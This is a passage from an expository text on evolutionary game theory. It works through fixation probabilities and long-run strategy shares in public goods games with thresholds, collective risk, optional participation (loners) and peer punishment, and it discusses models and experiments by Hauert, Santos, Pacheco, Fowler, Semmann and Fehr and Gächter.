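| Case | Infinite population | Weighted average of r(k) | r(5) | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over | Time with full cooperation |
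|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1.3, b = 4 | Tipping point at 19% | 6.01 | 7.23 | 0.0135 | 0.0003 | 98% |
| w = 1.1, b = 4 | Tipping point at 57% | 4.57 | 4.88 | 0.0053 | 0.0099 | 35% |
| w = 0.8, b = 6 | Stable mixture at 22% | 4.62 | 4.03 | 0.0042 | 0.040 | 10% |

With w = 1.3, a lone cooperator earns 0.23 less than the defectors but takes over the population more often than a neutral mutant would. Defection would be stable in an infinite population, but in the finite one, a few chance increases in the number of cooperators are enough for them to earn more than defectors.

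The opposite happens with w = 0.8. A lone cooperator earns 0.15 more than the defectors, so selection favors it at first, but it takes over less than half as often as a neutral mutant. The cooperators' advantage disappears when there are about 18 of them, and selection opposes them for the remaining 80 or so steps.

The case w = 1.1 lies in between. At β = 0.1, neither a lone cooperator nor a lone defector is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant, although the defector comes close. Defection is still the more frequent strategy because r(5) is below 5.21.

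Selection intensity can change whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In the first case, its fixation probability falls from 0.0135 at β = 0.1 to 0.0026 at β = 1, because stronger selection makes the initial losses harder to survive. Gokhale and Traulsen note in their 2014 review that under strong selection the test of stability for finite populations becomes the same as for infinite ones. Cooperation remains more common than defection in the long run at both intensities. At β = 1 the population spends practically all its time cooperating, because a lone defector is far less likely to take over than a lone cooperator.

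### When a mixture outlasts the wait for mutants

The 10% figure for w = 0.8 assumes that one strategy disappears before the next mutant arrives. At β = 0.1 this is reasonable if mutations are rare, because selection only weakly maintains the mixture of strategies. The payoff gaps between 0 and 18 cooperators add up to only 1.3. Multiplying this by β gives an exponent of 0.13, which is small enough that random drift can easily eliminate one strategy.

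At β = 10 the exponent is 13, and the mixture lasts about 100 million updates before the cooperators die out. If one mutant appears every 100,000 updates, an all-defector population soon gains new cooperators, about three in four of which establish themselves. At this rate, the population has 17 or 18 cooperators on average and is mixed more than 99% of the time. The formula for rare mutations predicts that the population consists entirely of defectors almost all the time. It would be accurate only if the mutation rate were far below one per 100 million updates.

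Hauert and McAvoy found the same problem in their numerical results. With diminishing returns and strong selection, their populations remained mixed even when the mutation rate was 1/N³. In games with a tipping point, however, strong selection quickly removes nearly every lone mutant, so the rare-mutation formula becomes more reliable as selection gets stronger, though the waits between changes become extremely long.

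The theorem's result that incomplete groups do not matter has the same limit. Returns in those groups determine whether a stable mixture exists and how many cooperators it contains, so they have a large effect on the average level of cooperation once the population spends its time in such a mixture.

### Public goods with a minimum number of contributors

Some public goods require a minimum effort. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in N-person Stag-Hunt Dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues studied a game in which a group produces nothing unless at least M members contribute. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* specifies that cooperators lose their contribution even if the group falls short, and that once M is reached, each additional contributor increases the total benefit. In the notation used here, r(k) is zero below M and constant from M upwards.

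Suppose that in groups of five, contributions of c = 1 are multiplied by r = 4 once at least M = 3 people contribute. A player then gains by contributing only when exactly two co-players do, because the contribution brings the group up to the minimum and raises the player's payoff from 0 to 1.4. Contributing lowers the player's payoff by 1 if fewer co-players contribute and by 0.2 if more do. As the number of contributing co-players rises, the gain from contributing therefore changes from negative to positive and back. In an infinite population, this produces a tipping point at 41% cooperators and a stable mixture at 82%.

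In a population of 100 with rare mutations, the long-run ranking depends only on r(5) = 4. At β = 0.1, the population spends 9% of its time in full cooperation, the same share as in a linear game with r = 4 and no minimum. If r were 6, the share would be 82% whether the group needed one contributor or all five, because a stricter minimum lowers the chances that a lone cooperator or a lone defector takes over by the same proportion.

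Here too, 9% is a poor guide when selection is strong enough to hold the population near the stable mixture for long periods. It would greatly understate cooperation, because more than four fifths of the individuals in that mixture contribute.

Pacheco and colleagues also found that selection can reverse direction when the population is not much larger than the group. With M = 3 and r = 4, cooperators earn 0.21 more than defectors in an infinite population with 60% cooperators. In a population of 10 with six cooperators, they earn 0.21 less. Defectors earn more in this small population whenever both types are present, so both the tipping point and the stable mixture disappear. As in the linear game, this happens because a cooperator cannot be its own co-player.

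### Contributing to avoid a collective loss

A group may also contribute to prevent a disaster. Santos and Pacheco (2011) modelled this in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, with climate change mitigation as the main example. Every player starts with an endowment, set to 1, and cooperators contribute a fraction c of it. If at least M of the n members contribute, everyone keeps what remains. Otherwise they lose it with probability p, the risk. Santos and Pacheco subtract the same cost c from a cooperator's payoff whether or not the group reaches M contributors, so in a failing group a defector expects 1 − p and a cooperator expects 1 − p − c.

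A contribution helps only if exactly M − 1 co-players contribute, because it then makes the difference between failure and success. In an infinite population the payoff gap is therefore

f_C − f_D = p × (probability that exactly M − 1 of n − 1 co-players contribute) − c

The probability that one player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold is low when cooperators are rare, because the group will probably fail anyway, and low when they are common, because it will probably succeed anyway. At intermediate frequencies, this probability can be large enough to justify the cost of contributing.

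Santos and Pacheco used groups of six with M = 3 and c = 0.1. A player's contribution decides the result at most 35% of the time, when 40% of the population cooperates. Cooperation can therefore persist only if the risk exceeds 29%:

| Risk (p) | Tipping point | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | none (defection wins) |
| 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 100% | 12% | 74% |

They then calculated the long-run distribution for a population of 50 with mutations and imitation errors. When the risk is high, the population spends most of its time with cooperators in the majority, whatever its starting point. When loss is certain, the tipping point of the infinite model corresponds to only about six cooperators in 50, so mutation and chance can carry the population across it. The population then tends to move toward the stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, and is unlikely to return to full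 defection.

The full-cooperation theorem gives a rough check. Each member of a full group contributes c and gains p compared with a member of a failing group, so r(n) is p/c. For groups of six in a population of 50, the threshold is 6.68. With c = 0.1, selection therefore favours full cooperation over full defection when the risk p is above 67%, whatever the minimum M. This calculation ignores the mixtures of cooperators and defectors in which the population spends much of its time, so cooperators can be common at somewhat lower risks.

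### Small groups and shared risks

Santos and Pacheco also compared groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48 in a population of 50, holding the ratio of cost to risk at 0.1. Cooperators were most common in the smallest groups, which led Santos and Pacheco to argue that local or regional climate agreements may be more promising than a single global one.

This result arises partly because the minimum is fixed at two contributors in one of their two scenarios, so even a group of 48 can do well with few cooperators. For that scenario, the next table gives the stable mixture in an infinite population and the share of groups that would reach the minimum. The last column shows the value that p/c must exceed for selection to favour full cooperation in a population of 50, compared with the model's value of 10.

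| Group size | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that reach the minimum | Threshold for p/c at N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 4.3 |
| 8 | 43% | 92% | 9.3 |
| 12 | 29% | 91% | 15.5 |
| 24 | 15% | 89% | 45 |
| 48 | 7% | 88% | 1,176 |

In this scenario, the share of cooperators falls by a factor of about 11 from the smallest groups to the largest, but the share of successful groups falls only from 97% to 88%. Small groups therefore have a much smaller advantage in avoiding the disaster than in their level of cooperation.

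In the other scenario, half of the group must contribute. The stable share of cooperators then falls less, from 80% in groups of four to 53% in groups of 48, as Santos and Pacheco also found for their finite population. But larger groups succeed less often, and only about 71% of the largest reach the minimum. This scenario supports their argument better than the first does, because larger agreements often need more participants.

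Small groups also favour cooperation for a separate reason when the population is finite. With p/c at 10, selection favours full cooperation over full defection only in groups of up to eight. In groups of 48 drawn from 50 individuals, a cooperator and a defector are almost always in the same group, so they usually succeed or fail together. Their chances of being in a successful group never differ by more than about 4 percentage points, which is too little to cover a cost of 10% of the endowment. Defectors therefore earn more whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors, and the mixtures predicted by the infinite-population model do not exist.

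In all these models, players make a single choice between contributing and not contributing. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* models a longer version in which six players from a well-mixed population invest 0, 1 or 2 units in each of ten rounds and must reach a target by the end. A player's payoff depends only on the total investments, but timing matters because players can react to what others have already invested. Many different divisions of the investment reach the target exactly, and a large number of these are Nash equilibria. Players therefore have to coordinate on who invests how much and when, as well as on whether to contribute at all.

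## The option to stay out of the game

In the models so far, everyone has to take part, so players can avoid exploitation only by defecting. In many joint efforts, people can also stay out. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a hunter can leave the party to hunt a hare alone. Its model adds a third strategy, the loner, who never joins the game and receives a fixed payoff σ instead.

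The payoff σ lies between 0, each member's payoff in an all-defector group, and (r − 1)c, each member's payoff in an all-cooperator group. In the running example the upper limit is 2, and we can set σ to 1. Groups of five still form at random, but loners decline to play, and the remaining S participants share the pool. A participant whose four co-players are all loners cannot play and also receives σ. Players choose their strategy before they know how many others will take part.

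### How the three strategies replace each other

Suppose everyone cooperates and earns 2. A single defector earns 2.4, so defectors spread and payoffs fall towards 0. Loners still earn 1, which is now more than participants earn, so they spread in turn. As they become common, fewer people share each pool, and a contributor gets back more of each contribution:

| Participants (S) | A contribution of 1 returns to the contributor | Gain from contributing |
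|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

A contributor gets back rc/S from their own contribution of c, which is more than c when fewer than r people take part. Defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group, but when groups are this small, cooperators can earn more on average across all groups, as in the earlier cases of Simpson's paradox.

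If 80% of the population are loners, about 69% of a participant's games have two players and another 26% have three. Cooperators then earn more than defectors on average, and two cooperators who meet also earn more than loners. Cooperation spreads and draws people back into the game. The groups grow until defectors earn more than cooperators again, and the cycle restarts.

### The cycle in a very large population

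Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, analysed this cycle with the replicator equation. Let z be the fraction of loners. With c = 1, the average advantage of defectors over cooperators is

f_D − f_C = 1 + (r − 1)z^(n−1) − (r/n)(1 + z + z² + … + z^(n−1))

A player who contributes in a game with S participants loses 1 − r/S. The average of this loss over the possible numbers of participants depends on the fraction of loners but not on what they earn. For n = 5 and r = 3, the average is zero when 46% of the population are loners. Cooperators increase relative to defectors when the fraction of loners is above that level and decrease when it is below.

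Participants earn, on average, (r − 1)c times the fraction of them who contribute. Loners therefore increase when this fraction is below σ/((r − 1)c), which is one half in the example. The two thresholds give a mixed equilibrium with 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors. A population that starts elsewhere, with all three strategies present, circles around this point indefinitely, and the size of the circle depends on where it started.

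This equilibrium exists only if r is greater than 2. In the smallest possible game, which has two participants, a contribution of 1 returns r/2 to the contributor. If r is 2 or less, contributing never raises a player's own payoff, however many people stay out. In that case, the population may have brief bursts of cooperation, but it always returns to a state in which almost everyone is a loner.

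Over a full cycle, all three strategies earn σ on average. Each strategy ends the cycle with the same share of the population it started with, so none can have earned more than the population average. Loners always earn σ, so the others must average σ too. This is better than the compulsory game, in which everyone ends up with nothing, but it is only half of what everyone would earn under full cooperation. The title of the 2002 paper refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Similarly, players keep changing their strategies but in the long run do no better than if the public good had never been available.

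A more productive public good does not raise this average. If r rises from 3 to 4, the equilibrium has 20% loners, 27% cooperators and 53% defectors. Many more people take part, but almost all of the additional participants are defectors. Participants must still earn σ on average, and a higher r lets them do so with a smaller proportion of contributors. For the same reason, a higher σ increases the proportion of participants who contribute. At σ = 1.5 and r = 3, the equilibrium has 40% cooperators and 13% defectors, and loners remain at 46%.

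Whether the oscillations persist depends on how players revise their strategies. If players always switch to the strategy that currently has the highest payoff, the oscillations die down and the population settles at the mixed equilibrium. If they copy a randomly chosen player whenever that player has had a higher payoff, the oscillations continue. Hauert and colleagues confirmed this in 2002 by simulating a population of 5,000.

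### How often each strategy prevails in a population of 100

In a finite population with rare mutations, the cycle consists of jumps between populations in which everyone uses the same strategy. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues calculated the probabilities of these jumps in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007) for the values used here: N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1. They used the older version of the Moran process, with a selection strength of 0.249. A lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.08, a lone loner takes over from defectors with probability 0.25, and a lone cooperator takes over from loners with probability 0.07. Jumps in the opposite direction are so unlikely that they hardly affect the result.

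Because the population can only move around the cycle, it leaves each state equally often in the long run. The time it spends in a state is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the probability of leaving it. With rounded probabilities, this gives 12.5 for cooperators, 4 for defectors and 14.3 for loners, or shares of 41%, 13% and 46%. More precise probabilities of about 0.082, 0.249 and 0.067 give the published shares of 39% cooperators, 13% defectors and 48% loners.

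The three probabilities differ because new mutants face different payoffs. A loner among defectors immediately earns 1 more than everyone else, so defection rarely lasts long. A defector among cooperators has a smaller advantage, of about 0.42. A single cooperator among loners has no advantage, because it has nobody to play with and receives σ like the others. When there are two cooperators, each meets the other in only 4% of its groups. Cooperators gain a substantial advantage only after chance has produced several of them, so the population spends the most time consisting of loners.

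The running example uses exponential fitness and a selection intensity β of 0.1, which is weaker:

| | Published case | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector takes over from cooperators | 0.08 | 0.042 |
| A lone loner takes over from defectors | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| A lone cooperator takes over from loners | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| Time with cooperators only | 39% | 41% |
| Time with defectors only | 13% | 18% |
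| Time with loners only | 48% | 41% |

*The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the 2007 paper, reports similar shares for a selection strength between these two cases, with 41% cooperators, 15% defectors and 44% loners.

Without loners, the running example spends only 1.5% of its time in full cooperation. Loners raise this to 41%, mainly by shortening the periods of defection. With one mutant per 100,000 updates, half of them loners, an all-defector population lasts about 2 million updates instead of 158 million. But 41% is not far above the 33% each of the three strategies would have by chance, so the option to stay out mostly removes the defectors' advantage and gives cooperators only a small one.

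The finite population also differs from the infinite one in its average payoff. With the published shares, the average is 0.39 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 1.26, somewhat more than σ. Cooperation also no longer requires r to exceed 2. When mutations are rare, the first cooperators in a population of loners meet no defectors, so they spread if (r − 1)c exceeds σ. With r = 1.8, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the population of 100 still spends about 18% of its time in full cooperation, whereas an infinite population would return to non-participation.

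García and Traulsen describe loners as a way for a population to move from defection to cooperation or, in models that include them, to players who punish defectors. Other models let loners punish too. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out* (2017), players miss games by chance rather than as a fixed strategy. This can also help cooperation, but in the two-player version a higher probability of opting out only temporarily slows the trend towards defection. A two-player game is a dilemma only if r is below 2, so opting out cannot make the group small enough for players to gain by contributing.

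### An experiment with students

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003), in *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, tested the predicted cycle with 280 first-semester biology students at three German universities. Semmann's doctoral dissertation, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes the experiment in full. The students formed 20 groups of 14 and played 57 rounds anonymously for real money. In each round, a computer selected six players from the group. Each first chose between joining the game and taking €1.25 as a loner. Those who joined then decided whether to contribute €1.25, without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.6 and divided the total equally among those who had joined. In groups of two or three, a contributor's share of their own multiplied contribution was therefore more than the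 €1.25 they had put in. All 14 students then saw the choices and payoffs on a screen.

To test each step of the cycle, the experimenters replaced the displayed choices with invented ones during the first seven rounds. Six groups saw mostly loners, eight saw mostly cooperators and six saw mostly defectors. In round eight, the first with a genuine display, the students' most common choice on average matched the prediction in all three conditions. It was to cooperate after seeing mostly loners, defect after seeing mostly cooperators and stay out after seeing mostly defectors.

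The display remained genuine for the next 50 rounds. When the most common strategy changed between rounds, it changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one. Some of these changes must have been accidental, since only six of the 14 students played in each round and the computer kept selecting different ones. But accidental changes should favour neither direction, so they cannot explain the difference.

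The average frequencies were fairly close to the equilibrium of the infinite-population model:

| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Loners | 42% | 33% |
| Cooperators | 22% | 29% |
| Defectors | 35% | 38% |

Students joined the game more often than predicted, and those who joined contributed 43% of the time, compared with the predicted 38%. Defectors earned an average of €1.46 per round and cooperators €1.32, while the model predicts €1.25 for everyone. The average across all three choices was about €1.35, far below the €3.25 each student would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

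Cooperation remained at around 30% of choices in the last 30 rounds, rather than collapsing as it usually does in public goods experiments. This comparison relies on other experiments because none of the 20 groups played a compulsory version of the same game.

The results also don't show how the students made their decisions. The model assumes imitation, but a student who saw many defectors could have worked out that staying out would pay more. If all players reasoned this way, the oscillations should die down over time. The stable averages in the later rounds could mean that this happened, or that the 20 groups were still cycling but out of step with each other.

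### Public goods that nobody can leave

A common objection is that people cannot opt out of some of the most important public goods. Hauert and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2007 paper, using the example of preserving the climate. They write that in such cases participation is obligatory and defection is widespread. Semmann makes the same point about the climate but adds that volunteering is possible in many other social dilemmas.

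A loner in the model neither contributes to the public good nor receives any of it, and its payoff σ does not depend on what the participants do. The model therefore fits activities whose proceeds go only to those who take part. Hauert and colleagues mention collecting mushrooms instead of joining a collective hunt, and growing potatoes on one's own plot instead of using common land that is likely to be overgrazed. A country that refuses to join a climate agreement counts as a defector in the model, because it still benefits from other countries' emission cuts. Its payoff also depends on what those countries do, since no country's income is safe from a changing climate.

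Even if countries could leave, smaller groups would not necessarily help. The cycle depends on participants dividing a fixed total, so that each contribution is worth more to the contributor when fewer people share it. A country does not gain more from cutting a tonne of emissions when fewer others benefit. If the return per head in the running example stayed at 0.6 whatever the group size, players would get back less from their own contribution than they put in, even in a pair. Two cooperators who met in a population of loners would earn 0.2 each, less than the loners' 1, so cooperation would have difficulty restarting.

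Cooperation in compulsory games may instead come from frequent experimentation with different strategies. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* compares games with and without punishers and loners. It finds that cooperation requires voluntary participation when mutations are rare, but that moderate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation even in compulsory games.

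## Punishment of defectors by other players

People who cannot leave a joint effort may still be able to act against those who do not contribute. Models of peer punishment add a strategy called the punisher. A punisher contributes c, as a cooperator does, and after the game makes each defector in its group pay a fine φ. Imposing each fine costs the punisher κ. If k members of a group contribute, with or without punishing, the payoffs are

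payoff of a defector = rkc/n − φ × (number of punishers in the group)

payoff of a cooperator = rkc/n − c

payoff of a punisher = rkc/n − c − κ × (number of defectors in the group)

The running example uses φ = 1 and κ = 0.3, as in Hauert and colleagues' 2007 paper. In a group with two punishers, one cooperator and two defectors, everyone's share of the pool is 1.8. Each defector pays two fines and ends up with −0.2. The cooperator keeps 0.8, but each punisher spends 0.6 on fining the defectors and keeps only 0.2. Punishment makes defection the worst choice in this group, but the cooperator benefits from the punishment without paying for it.

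### The invasion barrier

Consider first a population of 100 that contains only punishers and defectors. With i punishers, a defector has 4i/99 punishers among its co-players on average, and a punisher has 4(100 − i)/99 defectors. Punishers contribute, so they start from the usual gap of −0.424, and

f_P − f_D = −0.424 + φ × 4i/99 − κ × 4(100 − i)/99

| Punishers in the population | A defector pays in fines | A punisher pays for fining | Punisher's payoff minus defector's |
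|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.20 | −1.58 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −1.11 |
| 32 | 1.29 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
| 50 | 2.02 | 0.61 | +0.99 |
| 99 | 4.00 | 0.01 | +3.56 |

Punishers earn more than defectors only once there are 32 of them. Below that number, selection works against them. A lone punisher does far worse than a lone cooperator because it fines nearly everyone it meets. Above that number, as punishers spread, there are fewer defectors to fine, so each punisher loses less payoff from fining and each defector loses more from being fined. Punishment makes the game a stag hunt, with a tipping point at about 31% punishers.

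Most of this barrier comes from the cost of fining. If fines cost nothing to impose, 11 punishers would be enough.

### Contributors who do not punish

At β = 0.1, a lone defector has about a 1 in 7 million chance of taking over a population made up entirely of punishers. If one mutant appeared per 100,000 updates and every mutant were a defector, the punishers would last around 700 billion updates on average.

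Cooperators are a greater danger to punishers than defectors are. Without defectors, punishers have nobody to fine, so they earn exactly as much as cooperators. A lone cooperator among punishers is then a neutral mutant and takes over with probability 1/N, or 0.01. If half the mutants are cooperators, an all-punisher population lasts only about 20 million updates. Once cooperators have replaced the punishers, defectors can spread as usual.

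When defectors are present, cooperators do better than punishers. With 10 defectors in the population, a punisher spends 0.12 per game on fining them and a cooperator spends nothing. Theorists call such cooperators second-order free riders, because they contribute to the public good but not to the punishment that protects it.

However, this protection does not require many punishers. The difference between cooperators' and defectors' payoffs is −0.424 + φ × 4i/99, whatever the rest of the population does, so defectors earn less than cooperators as long as there are at least 11 punishers. Cooperators can therefore replace most of the punishers without giving defectors an advantage. If chance or selection leaves ten or fewer punishers, defectors earn more than cooperators.

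### Compulsory and voluntary games

Hauert and colleagues combined punishment with the option to stay out. Their population of 100 could contain cooperators, defectors, loners and punishers. They set σ = 1, kept mutations rare, and used the same update rule and selection strength as for the loner cycle without punishers. The following table gives the long-run shares of time. Its last two rows show results from the same method for the running example, with exponential fitness and β = 0.1.

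| Game | Punishers | Cooperators | Loners | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishers | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Voluntary, with punishers | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Compulsory, running example | 23% | 5% | – | 72% |
| Voluntary, running example | 62% | 20% | 10% | 8% |

In the 2007 version of the compulsory game, punishers might as well not exist. Cooperators drift in among them, defectors take over from the cooperators with probability 0.08 per mutant, and then the invasion barrier keeps new punishers out. In the voluntary game, the population leaves the all-defector state by another route:

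| Change of the whole population | Probability per mutant |
|---|---|
| Defectors to loners | 0.25 |
| Loners to cooperators | 0.07 |
| Loners to punishers | 0.07 |
| Cooperators to defectors | 0.08 |
| Cooperators to punishers, or the reverse | 0.01 |

As in the game without punishers, loners soon replace defectors. The first punishers among the loners have no defectors to fine, so they are just as likely to spread as cooperators. Punishers therefore never have to cross the barrier, because they become common while defectors are absent. By the time a defector appears, there are 100 punishers.

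About half the time, cooperators replace the loners instead, and the population usually goes through the cycle again. Eventually punishers take over, and cooperators are then likely to replace them only by neutral drift, with probability 0.01 per cooperator mutant. This is the slowest exit from any of the four states, so the population spends 72% of its time in the punisher state. The average payoff is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. Loners make up only 9% of the total, but punishers would rarely take over without them.

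Punishers meet few defectors while they are spreading, so the payoff they lose by punishing has a limited effect. In an earlier version of the paper, each fine reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the defector's by 2, and selection was somewhat weaker. Punishers still made up the population 67% of the time. In a population of 1,000, this figure rose above 80% because a neutral cooperator then has only one chance in 1,000 of taking over.

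The assumption that every strategy mutates into every other equally often matters more. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* examines the role of mutation in the four-strategy game. If punishers mutate into plain cooperators ten times as often as before, perhaps because forgetting to punish is an easy mistake, and all other mutation rates stay the same, the transition probabilities above imply that the population consists of punishers 21% of the time instead of 72%, and of cooperators 41% of the time.

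### Fowler's model and its critics

Fowler (2005) introduced the idea that loners could make it possible for punishers to spread, in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*. In his model, the population is very large, all participants share one public good, and strategy frequencies change according to the replicator equation. Punishers fine defectors and impose a smaller fine on cooperators who do not punish. Fowler proved that an all-punisher population is the only evolutionarily stable one, provided that mutual contribution pays more than staying out and that the fine on defectors exceeds the cost of contributing. The fine on non-punishing cooperators can be arbitrarily small, since any fine puts them at a disadvantage.

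Hauert and colleagues objected to two of Fowler's assumptions. The first is that a single contributor can play the public goods game alone. In his example, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, one contributor in a population of loners earns 2, as much as if the entire population were contributing. This removes the risk that makes a joint effort different from a solitary one. The second is that punishers fine cooperators even when there are no defectors. Without defectors, nobody has failed to punish one, so punishers could not tell cooperators from other punishers.

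The second objection seems more damaging because Fowler's result depends on the fine on non-punishers, which stops cooperators from drifting into the all-punisher population.

 Without it, cooperators and punishers earn the same whenever defectors are absent.

Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006), in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, modeled more explicitly who plays with whom. In their model, loners do not guarantee that punishers will spread in a very large population. Depending on its starting point, the population ends up either with a mixture of punishers and cooperators or in the endless cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners, with no punishers.

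Fowler's conclusion holds in the 2007 model because the population is finite. Chance can then move the population from the cycle to the all-punisher state, and occasionally back, so the starting point no longer matters in the long run. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues compared the two settings in detail in *Public Goods with Punishment and Abstaining in Finite and Infinite Populations* (2008) and attributed the difference to this randomness.

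### Fining non-punishers and loners

Hauert and colleagues found that letting punishers also fine second-order free riders, the cooperators who do not punish defectors, made almost no difference. In their model, punishers could fine a cooperator only when the group also contained a defector whom the cooperator had failed to punish. When mutations are rare, punishers, cooperators and defectors are hardly ever present together, so punishers can seldom impose this fine. Hauert and colleagues also noted that experimental evidence of people punishing non-punishers seemed to be lacking.

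When punishers fine loners as heavily as defectors, punishers' share of the time drops from 72% to 40%, while loners' share rises to 28%, cooperators' to 24% and defectors' to 8%. A punisher who appears in a population of loners now has to impose four fines in every game, which lowers its payoff by 1.2 in total, and its chance of taking over falls from 0.07 to 0.005. Punishers can then rarely establish themselves by replacing loners, as they did before, and have to rely mainly on drifting in among cooperators. Coercing people to take part does, however, make an all-punisher population more stable once it is established.

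### Weak selection puts punishers first

The finding that defectors win the compulsory game depends on how strong selection is. Wang and colleagues calculated the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers in that game for weak selection and rare mutations. With a constant multiplication factor, their result can be written as

share of cooperators ≈ 1/3 + (β/9) × S

share of punishers ≈ 1/3 + (β/9) × (S + F)

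share of defectors ≈ 1/3 − (β/9) × (2S + F)

where S = c[r(N − n)/n − (N − 1)] and F = (φ − κ)N(n − 1)/2.

S is the summed payoff gap between cooperators and defectors, which is −42 in the running example. F is the net effect of punishment, summed the same way. Over the 99 mixed compositions of punishers and defectors, a defector pays 200 fines in total and a punisher imposes 200, so F is 200 × 0.7 = 140. The numbers multiplying β/9 are therefore +98 for punishers, −42 for cooperators and −56 for defectors, which ranks punishers first and defectors last.

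The formula for cooperators doesn't include punishment. Under weak selection, any share that punishers gain from a higher fine comes entirely from defectors. In the general version of the model, the multiplication factor can vary with the make-up of the group, but only its values for all-cooperator and all-punisher groups matter.

Punishers are more common than defectors if 2F > −3S. In the running example, the fine must exceed the cost of fining by more than 0.315. The earlier version of the 2007 paper gives the corresponding condition for large populations, where the limit is 0.3. The simulations by Wang and colleagues used fines of only 0.1, at a cost of 0.01, so at r = 3 defectors would still be more common than punishers.

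With φ = 1 and κ = 0.3, by contrast, punishers lead whenever r is above 0.3, even if r is below 1 and contributing destroys wealth. If r is 0.5, everyone in an all-punisher population loses 0.5 per game, yet punishers are still more common than defectors under weak selection. Punishment can therefore enforce harmful customs as well as useful ones. Fowler argued that voluntary participation prevents this, because people leave an activity when they would do better by staying out.

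The next table follows the compulsory running example from no selection to strong selection, using the full formula for fixation probabilities instead of the approximation:

| β | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 72% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Punishers lose their lead at a β of about 0.05 because of the invasion barrier. Over the first 31 compositions, punishers earn less than defectors by a total of 24.7, and over the remaining 68 they earn more by a total of 122.7. Under weak selection, the two sums offset each other, leaving punishers ahead by 98. But a lone punisher's strategy has to spread through the compositions where punishers earn less before it reaches those where they earn more. At β = 0.1, a lone punisher takes over from defectors about once in 400 attempts,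 which is more often than a lone cooperator does. At β = 1, it succeeds about once in 570 billion attempts.

When people can stay out, stronger selection instead increases the share of time with punishers only. *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* uses the strongest form of imitation, in which a player always copies a role model who earns more and never one who earns less. Fixation probabilities then depend on which strategy earns more but not on the size of the difference. In the voluntary game, a population of N players spends (N + 2)/(N + 8) of the time with punishers only. For N = 100 this is 94%, compared with 62% at β = 0.1. Strong selection makes the jumps from cooperators to defectors and from defectors to loners almost certain, but does not speed up the neutral drift that ends the punishers-only state.

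### Frequent experimentation

All these shares assume rare mutations. *Exploration dynamics* also examines populations in which players often try strategies at random, with the same values of N, n, r, c, φ and κ as the running example. Without punishers, defectors outnumber cooperators in the compulsory game at every mutation rate. With punishers, defectors dominate only when mutations are rare. At a mutation rate of about 0.2, the model has two stable mixtures, one mostly defectors and the other mostly cooperators, and chance can move the population between them. At 0.5, the model has only one stable mixture, in which cooperators are the most common type.

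Defection becomes unprofitable once there are 11 punishers, which helps to explain this. If a fraction μ of players switch at random among three strategies, each strategy keeps an average share of at least μ/3, so at μ = 0.5 punishers make up at least a sixth of the population on average. That is enough for cooperators to earn more than defectors. Punishers do poorly because random switching also keeps producing defectors, whom they have to fine, and they only slightly outnumber the defectors. Adding loners barely changes the outcome at these switching rates.

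The paper defends mutation rates above 10% as reasonable for people because about 20% of players cooperate in compulsory games without punishment, even though defection is dominant. The strategy-updating experiment with students also suggests high rates. But if some of these strategy changes are deliberate, a model that treats them as noise cannot predict how fines will affect them.

### What people do when they can punish

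*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 240 students played in groups of four, with new co-players every round, so that nobody could profit later from having punished a free rider. Each student received 20 money units per round, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each member of the group. In one condition, players could then see what the others had given and pay 1 unit to reduce another player's earnings by 3, which is close to the ratio of 0.3 to 1 in the running example. A player gained 12 units by keeping all 20, and the other three could cancel that gain by spending 4 units between them.

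Students initially contributed slightly more than half of their money when they could not punish each other and close to 60% when they could. The gap widened over six rounds. In the last round, 59% of the students contributed nothing when punishment was impossible, while 39% contributed everything when it was possible. Most students (84%) punished at least once, and about three quarters of the punishments were given by above-average contributors to below-average ones.

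These results support the theory's prediction that defection brings no advantage in populations with many punishers. They cannot show how punishers became common, because the share of punishers among the students was already well above the invasion barrier when the experiment began. Six rounds are also too few to show whether second-order free riding would gradually reduce punishment.

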